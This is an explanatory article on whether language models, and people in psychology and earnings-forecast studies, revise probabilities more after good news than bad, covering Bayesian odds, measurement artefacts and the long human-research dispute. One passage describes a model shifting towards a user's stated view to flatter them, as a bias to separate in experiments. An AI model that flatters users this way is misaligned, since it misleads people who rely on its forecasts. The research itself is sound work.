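# Do language models update faster on good news than on bad news?

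## What counts as uneven updating on good and bad news

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer an uncertain question with a probability, and they usually revise it when a user adds new evidence and asks again. Psychologists have long asked whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after equally strong bad news, and researchers have begun to ask the same of language models. A model that gives good news too much weight will drift towards overly optimistic conclusions, even if every report it reads is accurate. This matters to anyone who relies on a model to revise a forecast, a diagnosis or a plan.

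Suppose a user describes a new venture and asks a model how likely it is to succeed, and the model answers 20%. The user then shares a report that a large customer has signed and asks again, and the model answers 50%. In a separate run of the same conversation, the user shares a report that a large customer has pulled out, and the model answers 6%. The good news moved the answer by 30 percentage points and the bad news by 14. If the two reports are equally strong evidence, 50% and 6% are the correct answers under probability theory, to the nearest point, so the larger move on good news is not by itself a sign of optimism.

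"Faster" and "speed", in this context, refer to the size of the update per piece of evidence. They have nothing to do with seconds of computation or the number of turns in a conversation. (Studies of slot-machine games fit a related quantity, the learning rate.)

### One piece of evidence on three scales

The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule links them, most simply in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

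posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose ventures that succeed produce a report like the favourable one four times as often as ventures that fail. The ratio is then 4, which raises the odds from 1/4 to 1 and the probability from 20% to 50%. An equally strong unfavourable report has a ratio of 1/4, which lowers the same starting odds to 1/16 and the probability to 5.9%.

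Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper made public decades later, called this the factor principle. Its worked example also starts from one in five, the share of men who die of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes, so learning that a man died in bed multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3. Real cases involve many such factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying the factors. His unit was the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and the death in bed is worth 4.3. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. The venture's two reports are worth 6 decibans each, one for and one against.

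Evidence of equal strength always moves a Bayesian by equal amounts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, the venture starts at −1.39, and the reports take it to 0 or to −2.77, a step of 1.39 either way. These steps are unequal in percentage points. They are also unequal under a common correction, which divides each move by its headroom, the distance left to 100% or 0%. From 20%, a rise of 30 points is 0.375 of the 80 points available above, while a fall of about 14 points is 0.71 of the 20 available below. A Bayesian therefore seems to favour good news in percentage points and bad news in shares of headroom. From a prior of 80%, both apparent biases reverse.

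| Prior | After ratio 4 | After ratio 1/4 | Points up / down | Share of headroom up / down | Log-odds up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | 30 / 14 | 0.375 / 0.71 | 1.39 / 1.39 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 30 / 30 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 1.39 / 1.39 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 50% | 14 / 30 | 0.71 / 0.375 | 1.39 / 1.39 |

The choice of scale can change the sign of a published result. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had a model estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would soon need a ventilator, then showed it slightly worse or slightly better breathing measurements. The average rise in estimated risk was 4.78 points larger than the average fall. But when each change was divided by its headroom, the distance the estimate could have moved in that direction, the fall was larger by 0.030. A Bayesian starting below 50% would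 show the same reversal if the evidence were equally strong in both directions. When the measurements changed a lot, the rise was larger on both scales, by 19.65 points and by 0.158 of headroom. No Bayesian with equally strong evidence can produce that result from a single starting point. Agreement between the two scales is therefore better evidence of uneven updating than a result on either scale alone, although averaging over patients with different starting risks weakens the inference.

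Log-odds are hard to use near 0% and 100%, where they go to infinity. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that three models, asked directly for a probability, put between 25% and 42% of their answers at or below 5% or at or above 95%. A model that has already answered 100% cannot go any higher in response to further support. Rounding also distorts changes in log-odds. If the model in the venture example reasoned perfectly but reported only to the nearest ten, its 5.9% would become 10%, and its fall in log-odds would shrink from 1.39 to 0.81. An analyst would mistake the effect of rounding for a strong preference for good news.

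### A rosy level is different from an uneven update

A model can also be too hopeful without updating unevenly. If the evidence supports a 20% chance that the venture succeeds, a model that always states twice the odds that the evidence supports starts at 33%, rises to 67% on the favourable report and falls to 11% on the unfavourable one. Every answer is too high, yet each report moves the log-odds by the full 1.39. This constant lean in the stated probabilities is a level bias.

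A second model might start correctly at 20% and respond correctly to the favourable report, but give the unfavourable one only half its weight in log-odds. After the unfavourable report alone, it also reaches 11%, so that answer can't distinguish the two models. Even after one report of each kind, both models are at 33%, while the correct answer is back at 20%. The models differ in their first answer, before any report, and over a long run of mixed news. After ten reports of each kind, the model with the level bias is still at 33%, while the second model has reached 99.6%.

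*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* makes the same separation in people. Participants drew samples to judge which of two states they were in, one of which was desirable. A computational model fitted to their choices indicated that they started closer to the desirable conclusion and also accumulated evidence faster when they were in the desirable state. The effect of a biased start alone would fade as evidence came in, whereas unequal weighting can make the error grow.

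Other biases can look like a response to good news. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, gives separate weights to favourable and unfavourable observations and defines a good-news effect as a larger weight on the favourable ones. Equal weights below 1 mean that a person underreacts to all news. In his laboratory, 88 people guessed the share of red balls in an urn from a few draws, and in half of the tasks they earned a cent for every red ball in the urn. In those tasks, a run of red balls is good news, but it is also a streak, and many people read too much into streaks of any colour. When he added a further family of biases to the statistical model, 28.6% of the earlier optimistic classifications and 25.7% of the pessimistic ones disappeared, mostly when the model allowed for streaks. Most studies of language models fit far simpler statistical models to their data,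 so they risk mistaking other biases for a response to good news.

### Four things that people call good news

Across the experiments on language models, "good news" can refer to four different relations between the evidence and the question, even though its meaning seems obvious in the venture example. A result about one of these relations may not hold for the others.

In the plainest sense, good news raises the chance of an outcome people want, such as a venture succeeding or a patient recovering. This doesn't imply that the model wants the outcome. Good news doesn't always raise the probability being estimated. Zeng and Zhang asked for the risk of needing a ventilator, so in their experiment good news lowers the probability.

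Evidence can also be welcome because it confirms an answer the model has already given, even if the outcome isn't good or bad for anyone. Updating more on evidence that agrees with an earlier belief or choice is a confirmation asymmetry. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with models giving far more excess weight to advice that opposed their first choice than to advice that supported it.

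A model's updates can also reflect agreement with the user. If the user says that the venture will do well, a model that moves towards that view may be flattering the user or treating an informed person's opinion as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the two by attributing the same prediction first to an unnamed third party and then to the user. Any extra movement in the second case cannot come from the content of the prediction, though a user might conceivably know more than a stranger.

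Last, evidence may simply favour the answer "yes". Jhang's experiment measures movement towards or away from accepting a statement as true, whether the statement describes a picnic or an accident. A model that tends to say yes would respond too strongly to evidence for the statement, and if all the questions were about pleasant things, this tendency would look just like optimism.

The favourable report on the venture is good news in the plain sense because it makes success more likely. It also goes against the model's first answer, since an estimate of 20% implies that the venture will probably fail. It may please a user who founded the company but not one who is betting against it. It supports "yes" only because the question was about success; if the user had asked for the chance of failure, the same report would have supported "no". An experimenter can vary each of these properties while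 holding the others fixed, and rewording the question is the easiest such check.

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) did this with people for the first two senses in *The Heart Trumps the Head*. Before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked 900 participants which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win, then presented evidence that fitted or contradicted the wish or the expectation. Participants updated more when the evidence suited their wishes, whether or not it suited their expectations.

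### Stated beliefs, base models and chat models

All the language-model probabilities above are stated beliefs, meaning numbers that a model produces when asked. Atwell and colleagues take this sense of "belief" from economics and do not assume that the number matches a hidden internal state. Stated beliefs are enough for studying uneven updating, because a doctor or an investor acts on the stated number.

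The way researchers ask for an estimate still affects the answer. Jhang describes a situation to the model in one sentence, with or without a second sentence that gives evidence, and asks how likely a statement is to be true, with the answer as a percentage on the final line. The prior and the posterior come from separate calls, so the model never sees its earlier number. Zeng and Zhang instead show the model the previous estimate, as a hospital system that tracks a patient might. When they changed only that number, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points.

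Small changes in wording can create an imbalance. Jhang introduced the same evidence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In OLMo-2, a small open model, the second wording cut the average rise after supporting sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7, while the average fall after opposing sentences stayed at about 26. In OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, it mostly reduced the fall after opposing sentences, from 24.7 points to 16.5. These breakdowns were exploratory, but they make it hard to attribute a lopsided result to the model alone.

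It also matters whether the model is a base model or a chat model. Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It continues a passage and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training then turns it into a chat model, typically with example answers to imitate and with preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. If people like hopeful answers, post-training is a plausible cause of faster updating on good news. The natural test is to compare a base model with the chat model made from it.

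That comparison needs care because researchers often measure the two differently. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied only base models. Instead of asking for percentages, they measured the probability a model assigned to competing continuations, such as "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier remark about liking social observers. They then compared the shift in log-odds with the shift that the model's own likelihoods implied. Overall, the shifts were too small in every model, with slopes of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the models they tabulate, compared with 1 for a perfect Bayesian. Since neither author is good news, this is under-updating without any asymmetry between good and bad news. It gives some idea of how far from Bayesian a model may be before any preference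 training.

### When two pieces of evidence are equally strong

A model shows a good-news asymmetry if it updates more on good news than on bad news of equal evidential strength. Equal strength is the hardest condition to meet, because an experimenter can calculate the likelihood ratio exactly for draws from an urn but not for a report about a customer or a patient.

One approach is to match good and bad news by the size of the change in a measurement. In their strongest condition, Zeng and Zhang raised or lowered a patient's breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, within physiological limits, and made similar changes to oxygen. But equal changes in a measurement may not be equally strong evidence. For someone breathing 20 times a minute, a rise to 34 is alarming, but a drop to 6 would not be a sign of health.

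Atwell and colleagues ask the model for its prior, its posterior, and the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not. They then use the model's other answers to calculate what the posterior should have been. Suppose a model gives the favourable report a probability of 60% for ventures that succeed and 15% for ventures that fail. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so a prior of 20% should rise to 50%. This tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, but it can miss a bias in the likelihoods themselves. A model that overestimates how much good reports prove will give inflated likelihoods and then update consistently with them.

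How a model is asked for a likelihood ratio also affects its answer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, found that asking a model directly for the logarithm of the ratio gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign. It worked better to ask for separate scores, from 0 to 10, of how typical the evidence would be under each hypothesis, though these scores are only stand-ins for likelihoods.

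Many datasets don't record how strong the evidence is. Jhang's sentences have human labels only for direction, so he makes no claim about how far a model should move. His averages still look uneven. With the plain wording, supporting sentences moved claude-sonnet-5.5 up by 25.4 points and opposing ones moved it down by 18.6, while OLMo-2 moved much more on opposing sentences. Both models read sentences from the same pool, so the sentences alone are unlikely to explain the difference between the models, but different starting probabilities could.

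## People revising estimates of their own risks

The idea that good news changes beliefs more than bad news comes from experiments on people, many of whom were estimating their own risks. Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about whether the effect is real or a by-product of how they measure it. Researchers who test language models for the same effect can make nearly every mistake that the two sides have accused each other of making.

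### The belief update task

Much of the evidence comes from one procedure, the belief update task. Sharot, Korn and Dolan ran it with 19 young adults in a brain scanner (*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, 2011). Participants read a short description of an unpleasant event, such as car theft or Parkinson's disease, imagined it happening to them, and entered the percentage chance that it would. They then saw the average chance for a person in similar circumstances. After 40 events, they went through the list again and gave a new estimate for each. They then repeated the whole process with another 40 events.

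The average counted as good news if it was below the participant's first estimate and as bad news if it was above. The update was the difference between the participant's first and second estimates. In the published example, someone who estimates their risk of cancer at 40% learns that the average is 30% and lowers their estimate to 31%. Someone who starts at 10% learns the same average and raises their estimate only to 14%.

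In the experiment, 15 of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. A larger gap between a participant's estimate and the average risk warrants a larger change, so Sharot and colleagues also fitted a line for each participant relating the size of the change to the size of the gap. For every 10 points of gap, participants changed their estimates by an average of 7.2 points after good news and 3.3 after bad news. The slope was steeper for good news in all 19 participants.

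Some simpler explanations did not account for the difference. Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so selective memory was not the cause. All the events had average probabilities between 10% and 70%, and participants were told that the range was 3% to 77%, which left as much room to guess too high as too low. In half the trials, they estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, so good news meant a higher number than expected, and a preference for low numbers would have cancelled out.

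The scans showed that activity in one frontal region, the right inferior frontal gyrus, tracked the size of the gap after bad news, but less closely in people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire. Sharot and colleagues concluded that the brain partly fails to register errors that should make people more pessimistic. The comparison by optimism score used groups of 11 and 8 people, so the argument must depend mostly on the behavioural result.

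### Rankings of intelligence and looks

Nobody can say exactly how much a population average should change one person's estimate. Two teams of economists avoided this problem by giving people feedback of known strength.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked participants on an intelligence test and on their looks, and asked them what rank they thought they had. Each participant then learned whether they ranked above or below another participant chosen at random. In a group of ten, the person ranked third beats seven of the nine others, so the probability of each message is known for every possible rank, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the correct answer. After good news, participants' answers were fairly close to the correct one. After bad news, participants took little account of how strong the evidence was, and their answers were much harder to predict.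 When the rank had no personal meaning, the direction of the news made no difference.

*Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) used an even simpler signal. Students took an intelligence quiz and estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half. They then received "top half" or "bottom half" messages, each correct three times in four. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for one message and 1/3 for the other, so both should shift the log-odds by the same amount, 1.10, in opposite directions. Students changed their estimates too little after both messages, but they gave more weight to "top half". Both the under-reaction and the asymmetry were much smaller in a version that did not concern the students' own ability.

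These tests are cleaner than the belief update task because their good and bad news is equally strong by design, but they concern a different kind of belief. It hurts people to learn that they are less clever than they thought, and it may not hurt them in the same way to raise their estimate of their burglary risk.

### How an unbiased reasoner can look optimistic

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the result of the belief update task is a statistical artefact. Several of the same researchers had already criticized the evidence for optimism about personal risk in *Autism, optimism and positive events* (2013). They object that participants in the task learn the average person's risk but revise their estimate of their own, which may differ for reasons they know about, as when someone without a car has no reason to worry about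 the average risk of car theft.

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, set out the benchmark that Shah and colleagues proposed. It requires one extra question, which the original task lacked: what does the participant think the average risk is? Comparing that answer with the participant's estimate of their own risk gives a likelihood ratio for everything the person knows about themselves:

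likelihood ratio = odds of own risk ÷ odds of believed average risk

The participant then learns the true average, and the ratio carries over:

new odds of own risk = odds of true average risk × likelihood ratio

A careful householder puts her odds of a burglary at half the average person's. She then learns that the average risk is 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. Her own odds should become 3 to 14, a probability of 17.6%, whatever she believed before. If she had thought the average was 40%, her estimate for herself was 25%, and it falls by 7.4 points. If she had thought the average was 20%, her estimate was 11.1%, and it rises by 6.5 points. In both cases she was wrong about the average by 10 points and reasoned perfectly, yet the good news moved her estimate further in percentage points. In log-odds, the bad news was the stronger evidence, with a correct change of 0.54 compared with 0.44 for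 the good news.

The result depends on how people place themselves relative to the average:

| Own odds, relative to the average person's | Good news: believed 40%, told 30% | Bad news: believed 20%, told 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% to 17.6%, down 7.4 | 11.1% to 17.6%, up 6.5 |
| Equal | 40% to 30%, down 10 | 20% to 30%, up 10 |
| Double | 57.1% to 46.2%, down 11.0 | 33.3% to 46.2%, up 12.8 |

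A difference of one point is small, but the original scoring adds a larger error because it compares the true average with the participant's *own* estimate. The householder who started at 25% and learned that the average was 30% would count as having received bad news, although the figure was lower than the average she had expected. Her correct fall of 7.4 points would count as a move in the wrong direction, which lowers the average response to bad news. For people who think they run twice the usual risk, the error is to count bad news as good, which lowers the average response to good news.

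Shah and colleagues also simulated Bayesian agents and ran five experiments, none of which, by their analysis, gave evidence of optimistic updating. Some experiments included pleasant events, for which good news is a *higher* probability than expected, and participants responded more to bad news about these events. A real preference for good news should appear for both pleasant and unpleasant events, whereas a tendency to lower estimates more than raise them would look optimistic for burglaries and pessimistic for birthday parties.

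### Three tests in reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered each point with data. On misclassification, they cited two earlier studies that had asked participants what they believed the average risk was and had classified the news as good or bad by that answer. The asymmetry remained in both studies because few trials changed category.

Garrett and Sharot also challenged the simulation by Shah and colleagues, which gave 93% of its 52 artificial agents likelihood ratios below 1, so that nearly all of them believed they ran less risk than other people. Among 32 real participants, Garrett and Sharot found an average ratio of 1.12, which was not significantly different from 1, and a ratio of 1 produces no artefact. That average doesn't settle the matter, because most ratios can be below 1 even when their average is above it. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 differ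 from 1 by the same factor in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found an average ratio of about 1.55, although 56% of the individual ratios were below 1.

A safer method is to calculate the Bayesian answer for every trial and compare it with the participant's response. Garrett and Sharot did this for the same 32 people and found that responses were further from the Bayesian answer after bad news than after good news.

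Kuzmanovic and Rigoux designed an experiment to make this comparison. In each trial, their 27 participants estimated the average risk and their own, saw a stated average, and then revised the estimate of their own risk. Every earlier number stayed on the screen, so memory could play no part. The researchers secretly altered the stated averages so that the surprises were almost equally large in both directions, about 13.5 points for good news and 13.9 for bad. A Bayesian starting from the participants' own answers would have moved 11.0 points on good news and 12.0 on bad news. The participants moved 7.5 and 6.5 points, which is 68% of the Bayesian move after good news and 54% after bad news.

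This is the best answer to the objection that the bias is an artefact, since people lean in the opposite direction from the unbiased reasoner, which leans only slightly in this experiment. It also shows that people underreact to both good and bad news, a pattern that *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* describes as widespread. Its weakness is that participants may have trusted the bad news less. To create bad news, the researchers had to show high figures, averaging 59% against 34% for good news, and 60% of participants said afterwards that some of the figures seemed odd. If a 59% chance of some misfortune seemed less believable than a 34% chance, participants had a sound reason to discount it. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux did not measure how much participants trusted each figure.

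Garrett and Sharot's last test dealt with pleasant events, such as receiving a present or attending a friend's birthday party. They objected that Shah and colleagues had made up the statistics for such events and that most of the averages were low. When an average is low, people can guess far too high but not far too low. Larger errors produce larger updates, so the larger updates mostly follow bad news.

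To demonstrate this, they simulated participants who had no preference. Each one picked a first estimate at random, saw the average, and picked a second estimate at random between the two. With the averages Shah and colleagues used, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed significant optimism for unpleasant events and significant pessimism for pleasant ones. With averages centred on the middle of the scale, only 5% showed bias, as chance would produce.

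Garrett and Sharot then ran an experiment with averages centred in this way. They asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and used the answers to set the averages for 142 new participants, who estimated their chances for the coming month. For unpleasant events, participants moved their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved them by 8.7 and 7.8. Participants therefore moved further on good news for both kinds of event, as we would expect if people really favour good news, although the difference for pleasant events was less than a point.

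The simulation explains the critics' result for pleasant events, but it also supports their general claim that the task can produce a convincing asymmetry from participants with no bias. Which studies have this problem is still in dispute.

### Events that are neither good nor bad

If desirability causes the asymmetry, it should disappear for events that people consider neither good nor bad. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered versions of the task with neutral events and 300 participants in all. They still found what looked like biased updating, with participants changing their estimates more when an event was less likely than they had thought. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not interpret. They took both findings as signs that the method is faulty.

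Garrett and Sharot responded again in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023). They pointed out that the averages in the neutral experiments lay near 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, a skew they had already shown to create a false asymmetry. They also found that Burton and colleagues had left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of the combined results. With all 500 participants included, three of the four supplementary analyses no longer reached statistical significance. But their p-values were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, and the fourth analysis still showed the effect clearly, so the results fall well short of showing that the effect is absent.

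Garrett and Sharot's own replication is more informative. One hundred people estimated their chances of doing things such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and their average estimates were spread evenly around the middle of the permitted scale. The size of the update did not depend on its direction, and neither did the slope between gap and update that the 2011 study had used. Two other measures, including the ratio of each update to its Bayesian counterpart, showed significantly more updating when an event was likelier than expected. A third, the Bayesian update minus the actual one, gave the same result as Burton and colleagues had found. The replication therefore did not find the original effect on the standard measures, but it confirmed that the answer can depend on the analysis.

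Coutts (2019), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared how participants updated beliefs about their own performance, about outcomes that paid them money, and, as a neutral control, about matters with no value to them. Updating was about equally uneven in all three, partly because of the order in which signals arrived. The unevenness in the neutral control contradicts Eil and Rao, whose own neutral control showed no effect of the signal's direction. It also means that uneven updating alone does not prove that people are favoring what they want to be true.

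Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, tested participants who cared about the outcome only because it paid them. On average, they updated equally on good and bad financial news. Together with the results on intelligence and looks, this could mean that the asymmetry protects people's self-image and has little to do with desirable outcomes in general. But the voters Tappin and colleagues studied don't fit that explanation, because they favoured evidence that their preferred candidate would win.

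*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) also separates personal beliefs from general ones. Participants estimated the risk to themselves and to the population, and revised both unevenly. Their prior beliefs could explain the unevenness for the population, but not for their own risk. A language model asked about a patient or a company is always estimating a risk to someone else, so the human evidence gives weaker grounds for expecting an asymmetry there than its fame suggests.

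### How large it is, and when it disappears

Recent work with larger samples finds a much smaller effect than the first study did. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel, 2025) adapted the task to 20 harmful consequences of climate change. Participants estimated how likely each one was, read the scientific projection and estimated again. Among 109 people, there was no significant difference between good and bad news. Among 604, good news had the larger effect, and the average difference was 0.16 of its standard deviation across people (Cohen's d). In this larger sample, 47% gave more weight to good news, 33% gave more to bad news, and the rest treated them equally.

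On the same scale, the effect was 0.48 among the 27 participants in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's study and about 1.0 among the 19 participants in the 2011 study. Small studies tend to exaggerate an effect when striking results are more likely to be published. The comparison is imperfect because climate change is less personal than cancer or burglary. It is also more frightening, and Kube and colleagues suggest that a sense of threat shrinks the asymmetry.

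*Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues, 2018) supports that suggestion. The researchers made some participants feel threatened in the laboratory and also tested firefighters on duty, whose anxiety varied naturally. Under threat, the asymmetry vanished because people gave more weight to bad news.

Depression has a similar effect. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent replication, and compared 56 healthy people with 54 who reported moderately severe to severe symptoms. For unpleasant events, healthy participants changed their estimates by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad news, while depressed participants changed theirs by 10.5 and 11.3. For pleasant events, the size of the change did not differ significantly between good and bad news in either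 group.

The pleasant events look very different once each update is divided by the size of the participant's initial error:

| Group and type of event | Initial error, good / bad news | Points moved, good / bad news | Share of error, good / bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unpleasant | 24.1 / 22.4 | 12.5 / 8.0 | 0.52 / 0.36 |
| Depressed, unpleasant | 29.4 / 20.6 | 10.5 / 11.3 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
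| Healthy, pleasant | 13.8 / 30.7 | 7.8 / 7.8 | 0.58 / 0.30 |
| Depressed, pleasant | 15.3 / 29.5 | 8.8 / 10.3 | 0.60 / 0.38 |

By the measure in the last column, both groups strongly favoured good news about pleasant events. But in three of the four rows, the larger share of error corrected goes with a much smaller error. People may correct a smaller fraction of a large error than of a small one, whether the news is good or bad. The errors for good and bad news were nearly equal only in the healthy group's estimates for unpleasant events, where good news had the larger effect on both measures. The claim that depressed people treat good and bad news alike is harder to assess, because their errors for the two kinds of news differed in size.

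A real asymmetry could come from wishful thinking, but it could also come from trusting good news more than bad. Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, simulated agents that believe they live in a favourable environment and therefore treat good observations as more precise evidence than bad ones. These agents update further on good news even though they follow the rules of inference. The tendency disappears if they experience many upsetting events early in their simulated lives. The simulation does not show that people work this way.

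### What to copy in experiments on language models

Following Möbius and colleagues, experimenters should use evidence whose strength they can calculate. For example, a model could estimate the chance that a component is sound and then read the result of a test that is right three times in four, whichever way it comes out. Stating the test's reliability also gives the model less reason to trust good and bad results differently, though it might still doubt the statement. If the evidence is a population average instead, experimenters should first ask the model to estimate that average, then classify the news as good or bad by comparing the actual average with the estimate.

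With a language model, an experimenter can copy a conversation through the model's initial estimate, then supply good news in one copy and bad news in the other, so that both updates start from the same number. Human studies instead compare events that a person overestimated with events that the same person underestimated, which introduced unequal errors and skewed averages.

A neutral control should keep all the numbers and change only what is at stake. The component becomes a ball that may be red or blue, and the test becomes a report of its colour, again right three times in four. If the model's updates towards "red" exceed its updates towards "blue" by as much as its updates towards "sound" exceeded those towards "faulty", the value of the outcome did not cause the difference. Coutts's results are the reason to run this control even when the evidence is perfectly balanced.

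The experiment also needs both pleasant and unpleasant outcomes, with starting probabilities spread evenly around 50%. A model that is merely biased towards answering "yes" will then seem optimistic about a patient's recovery but pessimistic about a relapse, while one with a good-news asymmetry will update more on good news about either outcome.

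## Earnings forecasts by analysts and by language models

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and revise those forecasts as news arrives. Each company later reports its actual earnings, so researchers have a large record of how analysts responded to good and bad news and how accurate their forecasts were. Economists have argued for decades about whether analysts respond too strongly to good news and too weakly to bad news. Investors now ask language models for the same forecasts, so the tests used on analysts, and the objections to those tests, also apply to models.

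### What forecast errors reveal

An analyst's forecast error is the company's reported earnings minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too optimistic. If analysts give earlier news its proper weight, their errors should be unrelated to that news. Researchers check this with a regression, which fits a straight line to the errors plotted against the news. An upward slope means earnings tend to beat the forecast after good news and fall short after bad news, so analysts underreacted, while a downward slope means they overreacted.

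Suppose that half of any unusual gain or shortfall in a company's earnings lasts into the next year. If this year's earnings are 100 cents a share below normal, next year's will be 50 cents below normal. One analyst treats good and bad years unevenly, expecting 70% of a gain to last but only 30% of a shortfall. Another gives both the correct weight and then adds 15 cents to every forecast. In cents above or below normal, their records look like this:

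| This year | Next year | Uneven analyst's forecast | Error | Forecast with 15 cents added | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −50 | −30 | −20 | −35 | −15 |
| −50 | −25 | −15 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| +50 | +25 | +35 | −10 | +40 | −15 |
| +100 | +50 | +70 | −20 | +65 | −15 |

Both analysts are 15 cents too high on average, but the slopes of their errors against the news differ. The uneven analyst's slope is the correct weight minus the weight the analyst used, which is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 across the bad years and 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 across the good years. For the analyst who adds 15 cents, the slope is zero in both, because that analyst has a level bias and no asymmetry. Researchers must fit separate lines for good and bad news, because a single line through all four of the uneven analyst's errors would also be flat.

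Unlike most experiments on belief updating, this method works even if the good and bad news differ in strength, because each line compares the analyst's response with what followed news of that kind. But the method depends on outcomes, so a few extreme ones can tilt the whole line.

### Optimism, or a few disasters

By the late 1990s, some studies had found that analysts underreact to news, others that they overreact, and others that they are too optimistic. In *Inefficiency in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, Easterwood and Nutt (1999) tried to decide between these accounts by separating good news from bad. They found that analysts underreact to bad news and overreact to good news, like the uneven analyst in the table. This would be a good-news asymmetry among professionals whose forecasts anyone can check against reported earnings.

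*Biased forecasts or biased earnings?* (Abarbanell and Lehavy, 2003) showed that such results can depend on which statistic is used. The paper examined 33,548 quarterly forecasts made between 1985 and 1998, each an average across analysts, and expressed the errors as a percentage of the share price. The average error was −0.126%, which suggests optimism. But 48% of the forecasts were too low and only 40% too high, which suggests pessimism, and the median error was zero. The average was negative because earnings fell very far below a small number of forecasts. More forecasts were too low than too high because small positive surprises outnumbered small negative ones.

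The same few cases affect the slopes. When Abarbanell and Lehavy used the previous quarter's change in earnings as the news, an ordinary regression gave slopes of 2.306 after bad news and −0.835 after good news, the same signs as in Easterwood and Nutt's result. Abarbanell and Lehavy then replaced every number with its rank, so that the worst quarter counted as only one place worse than the next worst. The slopes became 0.130 after bad news and 0.157 after good news, which means that analysts underreacted to both.

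The apparent overreaction to good news also depended on how news was measured. The ordinary slope after good news was close to zero when earlier share-price movements or earlier forecast errors replaced earnings changes. Underreaction to bad news appeared with all three measures and both methods, but it came mostly from the worst cases. Dropping the tenth of the sample with the worst earnings changes moved the overall slope from 0.819, which suggests underreaction, to −0.559, which suggests overreaction. Dropping any one of the next eight tenths had almost no effect.

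Abarbanell and Lehavy warn against discarding the extreme cases without a reason, since analysts may fail to see how badly a failing company will do. They suggest that reported earnings cause part of the apparent bias. Managers have some freedom over accruals, the accounting entries that don't correspond to cash moving in that quarter, such as write-downs. The largest shortfalls tended to come with unusually large negative accruals, and the surplus of earnings just above forecast disappeared once the researchers removed unexpected accruals. If managers put many losses into one quarter and raise earnings in other quarters to just above the forecast, even an unbiased forecaster will seem biased.

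More recent work on the language of company announcements partly supports Easterwood and Nutt. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, studied 35,203 transcripts of calls in which executives present annual results to analysts. He trained one statistical model to predict analysts' forecasts from a transcript and another to predict the earnings that followed. He then had a language model rewrite executives' remarks to sound, for example, more upbeat or more uncertain, without changing the figures. More talk of uncertainty lowered the predicted earnings by 0.41% of the share price, but lowered the predicted forecasts by only 0.09%. Upbeat sentiment raised the predicted forecasts by 0.35% and the predicted earnings by 0.26%. Analysts therefore seem to overreact to upbeat sentiment and underreact to uncertainty. But they also underreacted to confident language and to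 guidance about the future, both of which predicted higher earnings, so a general preference for good news doesn't explain the whole pattern. The effects are also model predictions based on rewritten transcripts, rather than observed changes in analysts' forecasts.

### What analysts gain from leaning one way

Analysts have a reason to please the managers of the companies they follow, because managers can choose how much time and information to give them. This incentive is a common explanation for optimistic forecasts, but it can also produce pessimistic ones. The American Accounting Association's *In revising their forecasts of companies' current earnings, analysts accentuate the negative* (2019) describes a study by Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan of nearly 9,000 analysts over 71 quarters. The analysts lowered their forecasts of the current quarter's earnings about 19.5% of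 the time and raised them about 13% of the time.

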